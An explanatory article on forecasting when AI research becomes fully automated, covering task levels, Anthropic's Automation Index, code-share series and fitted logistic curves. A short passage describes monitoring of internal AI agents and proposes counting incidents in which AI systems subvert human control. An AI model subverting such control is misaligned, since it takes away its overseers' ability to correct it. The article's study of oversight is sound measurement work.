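# Can the Rising Share of Automated Work Be Projected to Full Automation, and Which Tasks Resist?

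## What it means to project the share of automated work

The automated share of a body of work is the fraction that machines do. It depends on the unit of measurement (tasks, hours, lines of code, or money) and on how independently of people a machine must work for its output to count. Projecting the share means extending its past values forward to estimate when it will reach a given level, usually 100%. Forecasters are particularly interested in AI research because AI systems that could do all of it would greatly speed up the development of better ones.

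Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a data series called the Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. On this scale, leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises.

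Two numbers are weak evidence about whether or when the share will reach 100%, so any projection from 26% to 100% depends on added assumptions about how the share grows. If it keeps gaining about 25 points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it keeps multiplying at the rate of those six months (taking the February value as 1%), it reaches 100% before the end of 2026. A curve that flattens out at 40% also fits both points.

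*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes extending trend lines as the standard method of AI forecasting and grants that it works well enough to count as the state of the art. The paper criticizes the choice of which trends to extend. Computing power and the length of the tasks that AI systems complete on benchmarks are easy to measure, but neither directly measures what forecasters want to know, which is how close AI is to doing AI research. The share of research tasks that AI does, tracked over time, would be a closer measure.

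### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks before asking what a machine can do. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the field, treats all production as a set of tasks. Making a car, for example, involves designing it, buying the parts, putting them together and welding them. Each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. A radiologist reads X-rays and also explains the findings to surgeons, and a machine may take over the reading long before the explaining. The automated share of radiology would then rise without any radiologist losing their job.

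The standard list of tasks for the American economy is O\*NET, a database that covers about 1,000 jobs. Epoch AI found it too coarse to describe AI research. The first task listed under the closest job is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost anything a software engineer does. So Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, some as narrow as watching a training run and catching problems. It split a task whenever the parts would plausibly be automated at very different times.

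The share of automated work depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a list has ten tasks and machines do five of them, so the share is 50%. If someone splits one of the human tasks in two, machines do five of eleven tasks and the share drops to about 45%, although nobody works any differently.

### Automating a task and assisting a worker

In Restrepo's model, a machine automates a task when it takes the worker's place in it. The technology lets a machine do a task that no machine could do any of before, and within that narrow task the machine is a perfect substitute for the worker, as a robot is in welding car parts. Restrepo distinguishes this from technical progress that leaves workers in their tasks, such as a nail gun that lets a carpenter fix more boards in an hour.

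With AI, the line between automating work and assisting with it is harder to draw, because the same system can do both. In its early statistics on the use of Claude, Anthropic separated automation, in which the AI directly performs a task, from augmentation, in which it works with a person and adds to what the person can do. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the distinctions "subtle and emerging right now" in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

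The pace of research can double while people still run it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic's research operation for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company had made roughly two years of progress in one, that human researchers remained in control, and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

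Some projections extend that pace rather than the automated share. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, gives a "naive extrapolation" that superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Evidence for a faster pace does not by itself show that the automated share is heading for 100%.

### Levels of automation

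There are many intermediate cases between a task done without AI and one done without people, and Epoch AI grades them from 0 to 5. The table illustrates each level with the example of planning a family holiday, which does not come from Epoch AI.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, in brief | A family holiday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not used | A parent plans the trip with a guidebook and a telephone. |
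| 1 | Marginal: handy for lookups or polishing, without changing how the work goes | The parent asks a chatbot whether museums in Lisbon open on Mondays. |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | The AI compares train times and drafts a packing list. The parent plans the trip and checks every line. |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The AI writes a plan for each day as instructed. The parent picks the hotels and fits the days together. |
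| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | The parent asks for "a week in Portugal for under €2,000", changes one hotel and approves the bookings. |
| 5 | Autonomous: end to end with little or no human involvement | The AI sees the school holidays in the calendar, then plans, books and pays for the trip. |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Sources also define the top level differently. Epoch AI allows "little or no" human involvement, whereas Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5 in Anthropic's index as work with no human in the loop, in which the system identifies a problem, determines what work is needed, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. A system that needed ten minutes of a person's time each month would meet Epoch AI's definition but not the stricter one.

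The choice of level changes the result far more than six months of progress did. In August 2026, the automated share of Anthropic's AI research and development was above 90% if level 3 is enough, 26% if the AI has to lead, and zero if it has to be autonomous, because Raj reports that Claude did not yet work fully autonomously in any measured area. The share of work that AI leads could reach 100% with a person still supervising every task.

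### What full automation could mean

Imagine a film studio that has automated everything except the work of one woman. She is very good at describing special effects to the AI, and she occasionally spots a small change that improves a script. Her salary is tiny compared with the budget, so the studio keeps her on for twenty years. When did film-making become fully automated?

If full automation means that no person is actually involved, it happened on the day she retired, or perhaps never, if the studio hired a successor. This measure depends on whether anyone is still involved, however little they do. A fleet of driverless cars with one remote supervisor for the whole country would not count as fully automated. Neither would a company whose machines did all of the chief executive's work while the law required a person to hold the post.

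Full automation can also mean that no task needs a person. By that definition, the studio may have been fully automated years before she left, because it could have made its films without her. The films would have been slightly worse, though, so the definition must also specify whether they have to be as good as hers, as good as the average film, or just good enough to sell.

A third meaning is about cost: machines could do every task more cheaply than people. Restrepo's model makes this one exact. Let a worker earn a wage *w* per hour and produce *ψ* units of a task in that hour. One unit then costs *w*/*ψ*. Let a unit of machinery cost 1/*q* and produce *ψₖ* units of the same task, at a cost of 1/(*ψₖq*) each. The task goes to the machine when

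1/(*ψₖq*) < *w*/*ψ*,

and full automation in the sense of cost is the state in which this holds for every task in the set. Take a translator who earns $40 an hour and translates two pages in that time, at $20 a page. A machine that does a page for $5 gets the work. If translators' wages fell below $10 an hour, the work would go back to people, though the machine had become no worse. The end point in this sense therefore moves with wages as well as with technology.

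In the model, firms minimise costs and machines are perfect substitutes for people within a task, so wherever machines are cheaper, no person is involved. Outside the model, people may stay involved even where machines are cheaper. Restrepo notes that a machine may still need people beside it, as office software needs engineers to maintain it, and that some customers prefer to deal with a human being. In other cases, a machine could do the task, but only at a price nobody would pay. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a level of capability at which full automation of AI research is possible "if we put aside cost constraints".

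For a forecast, the most useful of these meanings is whether a task needs human work, because this depends least on wages and employers' habits. Full automation is then the state in which no task in a stated set needs human work. But the published shares measure who does the work now rather than whether it needs a person, and people may keep doing a task for years after a machine could have done it.

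### The projection as an argument

With the terms fixed, it is possible to write out the reasoning that leads from a rising share to full automation:

1. The share measures what people want to know.
2. The curve of the past continues.
3. The ceiling of that curve, the value at which it levels off, is 100%.
4. The set of tasks stays the same.
5. The remaining tasks resemble those that machines already do.
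6. People will hand over the last tasks once machines can do them.

Therefore the share will reach 100%, and no task in the set will need a person.

In the case of AI research, people want to know whether AI could build better AI without them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued for internal figures because public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Premise 1 is that internal figures can show this, and that a percentage of tasks, hours or lines of code is a good enough proxy for AI's ability to carry out the whole process. The figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

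The next two premises concern separate questions, whether growth continues and where it ends. A logistic curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off, and it can follow that shape throughout and still stop at 60%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* lists three futures that Anthropic has sketched, which differ on these questions. In one, the trend stalls, which the company thinks unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. In another, efficiency keeps growing while people keep control of the direction, so some human work remains however much of the rest is automated. The automated share of AI research reaches 100% only in the third, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors unaided.

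Premise 4 concerns the denominator of the share, the set of tasks, which a projection to 100% treats as fixed. Tasks can drop out of this set. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems may never need to write a memo of key takeaways, as human researchers do, if they have other ways of communicating with each other. Tasks can also join it, such as the "meta-work" of monitoring AI agents, which *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found among the company's staff.

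The fifth premise lets a forecaster assume that the next 10% of tasks will be like those already automated. Results from a second company show how much tasks can differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March and 46% in October. These are success rates, not shares of all work. The rate also varied by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. If the fifth premise is true, progress on tasks like those in benchmarks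 carries over to these less clearly defined ones.

Premise 6 depends on what people decide, which the abilities of machines don't determine on their own. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development, so the share depends partly on policy. A forecaster who cares only about whether human work is still needed could drop this premise. But the published series measure what people have handed over, so if people refused to hand over the last tasks, the measured share would stay below 100% even if machines could do them.

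The probability that all six premises hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. Someone who gives one premise a 30% chance can give all six together at most 30%, even if they are certain of the other five. The figure will usually be lower. If six independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 53%. These six are not fully independent, since if the remaining tasks are of a harder kind, that is also a reason to expect a lower ceiling. Multiplying their probabilities therefore gives only a rough estimate, but the upper limit still holds. If a premise is false, full automation could still happen by a route that the past series does not indicate, but the rising share would no longer be a good reason to expect it.

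## How the share is measured and what the series show

Anthropic's three August 2026 figures for its AI research and development are above 90%, 26% and zero, depending on the level required. The company has also published a figure for its code, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of what it merged in May. These figures are compatible because each counts something different.

Anyone calculating the automated share must choose a unit of work, a weight for each unit, the level of independence at which work counts as automated, and a rater. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

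### One week's work, counted several ways

Suppose a small research team completes four tasks in a week. The table gives the hours each task would take a person without AI, what those hours would cost, how much code the task produces, and the level at which AI now does it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Choosing the next experiment costs the most per hour because the head of the team does it.

| Task | Hours without AI | Cost of those hours | Lines of code | Level |
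| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the training code | 20 | $2,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Watch the training run | 10 | $1,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Analyse the results | 8 | $800 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Choose the next experiment | 2 | $1,200 | 0 | 1 |

The automated share of this week is anything from 0% to 100%:

| Method of counting | Level 3 or above | Level 4 or above | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each task counts once | 75% | 50% | 0% |
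| Tasks weighted by cost | 76% | 60% | 0% |
| Tasks weighted by hours | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Lines of code | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Lines of code give the highest figures here because the task that AI does least produces no code at all.

The hours used as weights can be those a person would need without AI or those people spend now. Say the team now spends two hours supervising the training code, one hour on the training run, five on the analysis and two on choosing the next experiment. Only three of these ten hours go to tasks at level 4, so the share is 30% instead of 75%. If the AI improved until those two tasks needed almost no supervision, the share would fall towards zero. Weighting by current hours gives a task less weight as machines take it over, so it is a poor choice for measuring automation.

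Weights can also account for how often the AI fails. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting each task for its importance to the job and how often Claude succeeds at it. If Claude succeeds 90% of the time at a task that makes up 70% of a job, and 40% of the time at a task that makes up the other 30%, the result is 75%. A count of the tasks people bring to Claude would give 100%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company halved its forecast of the productivity gains from AI after analysing Claude's failures.

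The rater's judgment matters most near the boundary between two levels. At level 3 a person directs the AI closely, and at level 4 a person supervises. If an engineer glances at the training run every hour, one rater might call that close direction and another supervision. Moving this task from level 4 to level 3 would cut the team's hour-weighted share from 75% to 50%.

### The share of code

Code is the simplest thing to count. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code, which is code that the company has accepted into its codebase, in the low single digits before February 2025. That month it released a preview of Claude Code, a tool with which the model writes and runs software. By May 2026 the share was above 80%. (The Decoder had "over 90%" in its headline, so anyone who fits a curve to this series should take the value from Anthropic's own text.)

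Counting only merged code excludes code that engineers rejected, so the figure reflects some minimum of quality. But the amount of work in a line of code varies. If people and AI each write half of a program's functions and the AI uses twice as many lines per function, the AI's share of the lines is 67%. Anthropic grants that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and says that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

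The code share also leaves out how closely people direct the work. An engineer who specifies every function and one who describes a whole program in a sentence both end up with code that an AI wrote. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to review it instead. The code share would then be 100%, but people would still decide what to build and check the result. If writing code had taken up 30% of an engineer's week, the rise from 0% to 100% would have automated at most 30% of the job.

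Google has published a similar series. AI wrote about a quarter of its new code in October 2024, later half, and then three-quarters, with engineers reviewing it. Another increase of the same size would bring the share to 100%, and Google may well get there. That would be good evidence that its engineers no longer typed code, but only weak evidence about the rest of their work. Google's 75% also doesn't establish that it is slightly behind Anthropic, at 80%, because the two companies may count edits, test files and accepted autocomplete suggestions differently.

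### The Automation Index

Anthropic tried to cover all of its AI research and development in its Automation Index, including the parts that produce no code. Mint describes the index as a prototype that the company built by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic rates research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, with Claude making most of the ratings, and reports the share of work at each level. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that the company has plotted the index back to August 2025. Its monthly values are a better basis for projection than a pair of readings, though they cover only a year.

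In August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at level 3 or above, 26% was at level 4 and none was at level 5, so between 64% and 74% was at level 3 exactly. This means that on most of the work, people still gave Claude close direction and fitted the pieces together themselves.

A share above a threshold can also jump while the underlying work changes slowly. Suppose AI becomes more independent on every task by a tenth of a level each month, and half of all tasks start at 3.85. The share at level 4 jumps by 50 points in the second month, when these tasks reach 4.05, although AI progressed just as much in the first. Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% may have happened this way, with many tasks just below level 4 in February, but whole-number ratings can't show whether it did.

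*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly reaches near full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 forecast extends an existing series, but the forecast of near full automation has much less data behind it, because the share at level 5 was still zero in August 2026 and so has no growth rate to project.

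#### The task list

Epoch AI's list of research tasks shows how much the choice of tasks can matter to such an index. One of its six categories, running things, is divided into monitoring training runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable, each of which contains several tasks. The list divides tasks more finely where they call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about these tasks.

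Dividing matters of taste more finely makes the list more informative, but if every task counts once, it also gives more weight to work that people still do. A company could instead give more weight to automated work by splitting up its engineering tasks.

#### Internal records as evidence

Slack messages record only what people chose to write to each other. Staff may post about an agent that solved a hard problem overnight and leave out the ten small corrections that another agent needed, which would raise the ratings. The bias could also run the other way, because nobody has a reason to post about routine work that Claude does without trouble. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

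A study by METR, quoted by thezvi, offers a partial outside check on the index. METR interviewed about fifteen key staff at Anthropic and examined surveys, code counts and documents on autonomous research. It found that AI speeds up the company's research mainly as an assistant, which fits the index, where most of the work is at level 3 and none is at level 5. It also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. But its evidence came from the same company and partly from the same kinds of records, so it would probably share some of the index's errors.

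#### Claude as the rater

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. If Claude overrates its own independence by about the same amount every month, the 26% is too high, but the upward direction of the series is still informative. A change in the rater is more damaging to a projection, because if a newer version of Claude rates more generously than the one before it, the share rises even if nobody works any differently.

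Simple remedies would be to have a single version of the model rate every month's records, and to have people who don't know Claude's ratings rate a sample of the same tasks. If they agreed with Claude on tasks near the boundary between levels 3 and 4, the index would be much more convincing. Anthropic says it will embed third-party evaluators to monitor metrics of this kind, and they would be well placed to make these checks.

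The same problem affects another of Anthropic's series, the success rate of Claude Code. A separate Claude judges whether the agent clearly succeeded at what the user asked without needing corrections. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work people bring also cause short-term fluctuations.

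### A share that fell

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts customers' conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. Axios reported that the automated share was 43% in the first edition, in February 2025. On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, the share was 49% in August and fell to 45% in November.

Claude did not become less capable that autumn, but the automated share may have fallen because the mix of users changed. Suppose programmers account for 60% of all conversations and delegate in 60% of theirs, while everyone else delegates in 30%. The automated share is then 48%. If newcomers reduce programmers' share of conversations to 50%, the automated share falls to 45%, though no individual has changed their habits. Anthropic describes a similar difference between countries: early adopters in less developed countries tend to be technical users or people who use Claude for education,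 and use becomes more casual and personal as a market matures. Programming was certainly a large part of the mix at the start, since 37.2% of queries in the first edition came under computer and mathematical occupations.

People may also prefer to collaborate on some tasks once the product makes that easier, or start bringing harder tasks that need more discussion. The share alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

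Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface instead of using a chat window, and this use is mostly automated. If businesses came to account for more of Claude's use, the automated share of all use could rise even while the share on Claude.ai was falling.

The index is useful evidence about how people choose to work with Claude, and it gives a clear example of an automated share that fell while AI was improving. But it leaves out work that nobody brings to Claude, which makes it poor evidence about the economy as a whole. For example, an accountant who fully delegates one task a year to Claude and does the rest by hand adds one automated conversation to the index and no collaborative ones.

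### A fixed set of projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on a fixed set of 240 projects, so changes in the mix of work don't affect its results. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in October 2025. The projects are of the kind freelancers do for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. AI systems attempt each project, and people compare the result with what a professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it.

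At release, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six). By July 2026, the best score was about 16% (38 projects). The series measures ability more than use, and its standard is demanding because no person corrects the system partway through. Unlike a rise in the Economic Index, a rise in this score can't come from easier projects or different customers.

The 240 projects are still a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all freelance work of this type, a score of 16% would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Reporting the best of many systems also slightly overstates the result, because luck partly determines which system scores highest. And each project comes with a written brief, so even completing all 240 would not show that a system can work out what a client should ask for.

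*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from October 2026 that comes closer to research. AI agents try to discover a machine-learning technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent human-written paper the agents have never seen. The first comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

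This 15% is a fraction of an improvement, so it can't go on the same graph as a share of tasks, and it comes from a comparison with a single paper. Still, it may help explain how Anthropic can have Claude at level 3 or above on more than 90% of its research while agents working alone do badly. People at the company choose the problem and step in when the work goes wrong, which nobody does in the test.

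### What each series would show at 100%

Reaching 100% would mean very different things for these series, so how interesting a projection to 100% is depends on the series.

| Series | Published values | What 100% would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, merged code | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Claude writes all the code that Anthropic accepts. People may still decide what to build and review it. |
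| Google, new code | 25%, 50%, then 75% | The same at Google. |
| Automation Index, level 4 or above | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August | Claude does most of every research task, possibly with a person supervising each one. |
| Economic Index, Claude.ai | 43% in the first edition; 49% in August 2025; 45% in November | Every user delegates and nobody collaborates. |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% at release; about 16% in July 2026 | One AI system completes all 240 projects to a professional standard. |

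None of these would amount to full automation. The Remote Labor Index comes closest for the projects it contains, because it tests whether AI can do the work without help. Its value is the lowest of the five, and it includes no research projects. The Automation Index covers the right work for a forecast about AI research, but only its share at level 5 would bear directly on whether AI can do this work without people. That share has not yet begun to rise.

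### Proposals for better measures

In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET judged the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and called for more systematic collection of indicators. To improve measurement of the automated share, Epoch AI suggests that laboratories sort their internal records of AI use by task, so that "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next" become separate series. It also suggests asking researchers how much AI helps them with each task. A separate series for each task would prevent rapid progress in coding from hiding a lack of progress elsewhere.

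A commenter on Redwood Research's blog goes further and calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless, because having AI changes what work a company does. A staff survey at Anthropic provides some evidence of this. It found that 27% of the work done with Claude's help would not otherwise have happened. The objection applies strongly to comparisons between shares that are years apart, but less so over a few months or where the set of tasks stays the same.

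#### The share of spending that goes to capital

Other researchers have proposed measuring how a laboratory's research budget is split between people and capital, which in AI mostly means computing power. If machines take over researchers' work, capital's share should rise. Accountants already record these amounts, so nobody has to judge whether an AI "led" a task.

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on researchers, so the capital share is 60%. It then gives half of the researchers' work to AI agents, cuts the payroll to $20 million and spends $10 million on running the agents. The capital share rises to 78%. If the laboratory instead kept all its researchers and doubled its computing budget to train a larger model, the share would rise to 75% without any automation.

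It would therefore help to report the cost of running AI agents separately from the cost of training models. In the example, this cost rises from nothing to 11% of the budget in the first laboratory and stays at zero in the second. Anthropic gave METR data on its spending on agents over time, but the data aren't public. Even this measure can miss how much a laboratory depends on people. If one director earned $1 million in a laboratory with a budget of $1 billion, the capital share could be 99.9% while the whole operation depended on her.

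#### How researchers spend their time

Records of researchers' working hours would show where human work remains. Suppose writing code falls from 40% of the week to 10% while reviewing code rises from 10% to 30%. Two-thirds of the time saved on writing code has then gone into checking what the AI wrote, which a measure of writing time alone would miss.

Laboratories would do better to collect such data as the work happens than to ask people for an overall impression. In the staff survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, which could mean that it did most of that work or that it only answered occasional questions. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller, and METR found the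 staff's reports hard to interpret.

#### Oversight and computing power

Anthropic published the Automation Index alongside measurements of how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

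These numbers indicate how closely people supervise the work, which the levels leave out. Work at level 4 has a human supervisor by definition, but supervision can mean reading every line or approving a summary. If the number of agents kept rising while people still examined 50 cases a week, the work would move closer to full autonomy without any change in its rating. However, the 50 cases cover only this monitoring system and exclude any checks engineers make of their own agents. A related proposal is to count the incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, since a laboratory with many such incidents would have good reason to stop handing over work.

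In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power, so these percentages are an imperfect measure of effort.

#### Measuring the models

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure of the models that research produces, whoever or whatever did the research. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The model reads a text it was not trained on and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). With *N* tokens and a probability *pᵢ* for the token that actually came *i*-th, the logarithm of perplexity is

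−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*.

A perfect predictor would score zero. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models score below 0.8. According to the post, this number will stay informative as AI advances, whereas most benchmarks soon become too easy for models.

Perplexity doesn't measure how much of the research AI did, but it could be used to check the automated share. If AI led ever more of a laboratory's research and perplexity fell no faster than before, the automation would be contributing little to the part of progress that perplexity measures. To compare companies, all of them would have to use the same test text and make sure that none of it was in their training data.

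Automation Index results would be similarly hard to compare across laboratories. According to Campbell, Anthropic thinks that other laboratories could reproduce the index, with third parties validating the results. Two reports of 26% would represent the same amount of automated work only if the laboratories used the same tasks and weights, and if their raters, quite possibly two rival AI models, distinguished collaborating from leading in the same way.

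## What a fitted curve can and cannot say about the ceiling

Even if the automated share is measured perfectly, forecasting it requires choosing a curve to extend it. The usual choices are a straight line, an exponential and a logistic curve. The first two have no ceiling, so the forecaster has to cap them at 100%. The logistic curve has a ceiling, but early data constrain its value so weakly that the forecaster often ends up assuming it.

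### Three curves

Let *s*(*t*) be the share at time *t*. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points in every period:

*s*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*.

An exponential multiplies the share by the same factor in every period:

*s*(*t*) = *a* exp(*kt*).

A logistic curve has the form

*s*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t₀*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness, and *t₀* is the midpoint, when the share reaches half of the ceiling. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost exponential. Its gains are largest at the midpoint and shrink afterwards, and the share gets ever closer to *L* without quite reaching it. Even with a ceiling of 100%, then, a logistic forecast needs a slightly lower target, such as 95%.

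Sometimes a ceiling of 100% follows from the way a share is defined. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic began working more hours than people in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. If the staff's hours stay constant and the agents' hours keep doubling at regular intervals, the agents' share of all hours follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, even though people work as much as before. The share is 86% when agents work six times as many hours as people, and 98% when they work sixty times as many.

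### A fit through two points

Anthropic's Automation Index put the share of work that Claude leads at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Under 1%" isn't an exact value, so the fits below use 1% and are only illustrative. All four curves pass through both points.

| Curve | May 2026 | August | October | December | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 14% | 26% | 34% | 43% | 100% in February 2028 |
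| Exponential | 5% | 26% | 77% | 228% | Keeps growing |
| Logistic, *L* = 100% | 6% | 26% | 53% | 79% | 95% in March 2027 |
| Logistic, *L* = 40% | 7% | 26% | 35% | 39% | Never above 40% |

The exponential grows by 72% a month and passes 100% after about two and a half months. A share can't exceed 100%, so the exponential must fail by then, however well it fits the past. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% takes about seven months to reach 95%.

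A logistic curve has three unknowns (*L*, *k* and *t₀*), and two readings can fix only two of them, so for any ceiling above 26%, some logistic curve passes through both points. The starting value affects the projection much less than the ceiling does. If the true figure for February was 0.5%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 95% about a month earlier, whereas a curve with a ceiling of 40% never reaches 95%.

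A forecaster could use later readings to tell the two logistic curves apart, because they differ by 18 points in October and by 40 in December. But a reading of about 40% in December would not distinguish a ceiling of 40% from slow, steady growth towards 100%, because the straight line gives 43% that month. To distinguish those two, the forecaster would have to wait until well into 2027, when the straight line is well above 40% (it is at 68% by June).

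More past readings would help less. Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, and monthly values for spring 2026 could show whether growth was closer to a straight line or to one of the other curves. But the two logistic curves are never more than 3 points apart between February and August, and a rater could easily produce a difference of that size by moving a few tasks across the boundary between two levels.

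### Why early readings barely constrain the ceiling

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately

*s*(*t*) ≈ *L* exp(−*kt₀*) · exp(*kt*).

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in the product *L* exp(−*kt₀*), which stays the same if *L* doubles and the midpoint moves later by (ln 2)/*k*. In the fit with a ceiling of 100%, *k* is about 0.59 a month, so (ln 2)/*k* is about five weeks. A ceiling twice as high with a midpoint five weeks later would therefore produce almost the same early readings.

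The ceiling affects the data by slowing proportional growth, which is the slope divided by the share:

*s*′(*t*)/*s*(*t*) = *k*(1 − *s*(*t*)/*L*).

This growth rate falls in a straight line as the share rises, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. In principle, a forecaster can plot growth rates against shares and extend the line to zero. Suppose the share grows at a rate of 45% a month when it is at 10%, and at 40% a month when it is at 20%. The line then reaches zero at a share of 100%. If the second growth rate was really 35%, the line reaches zero at 55%, so an error of 5 percentage points in one growth rate almost halves the estimated ceiling.

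The estimate of the ceiling improves once monthly gains have peaked, because a logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling. But the estimate still depends on which S-shaped curve is used. A Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more slowly and rises fastest at about 37% of it. If gains peaked when the share was 30%, the ceiling would be 60% for a logistic curve and about 82% for a Gompertz curve.

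The automated share can also level off and then rise again. Suppose engineering makes up 60% of a laboratory's work and AI takes it over during 2026, but makes no progress on the other 40% until 2029. A logistic curve fitted in 2028 would match the data closely and show a ceiling of 60%, but that ceiling would apply only to the tasks AI had begun to take over.

### A projection from thousands of worker ratings

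Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) base their logistic projection in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* on much more data. They turned tasks from the O\*NET database into short written assignments and gave them to more than 40 language models. People with experience in each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that an AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more counted as success, meaning a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

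The first edition, with more than 17,000 ratings, covered tasks that take a person from a few minutes to several weeks. On tasks of three to four hours, AI succeeded about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. That edition projected average success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. A revision with 60,845 ratings projects 88% to 97% by 2030.

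The title contrasts two ways in which automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a rising tide, it improves on short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues found evidence of a rising tide. At an average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by only about 8 percentage points. A sudden jump is therefore less likely to surprise workers, but they also can't protect themselves by moving to longer tasks.

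In the paper's model, the last few percentage points of success take a long time to gain. Each year of progress multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. Going from 50% to 65% in five quarters raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9. At that rate, success reaches 90% in late 2028 but 99% only in 2033. Going from 90% to 99% takes longer than going from 50% to 90% because the odds must rise elevenfold instead of ninefold.

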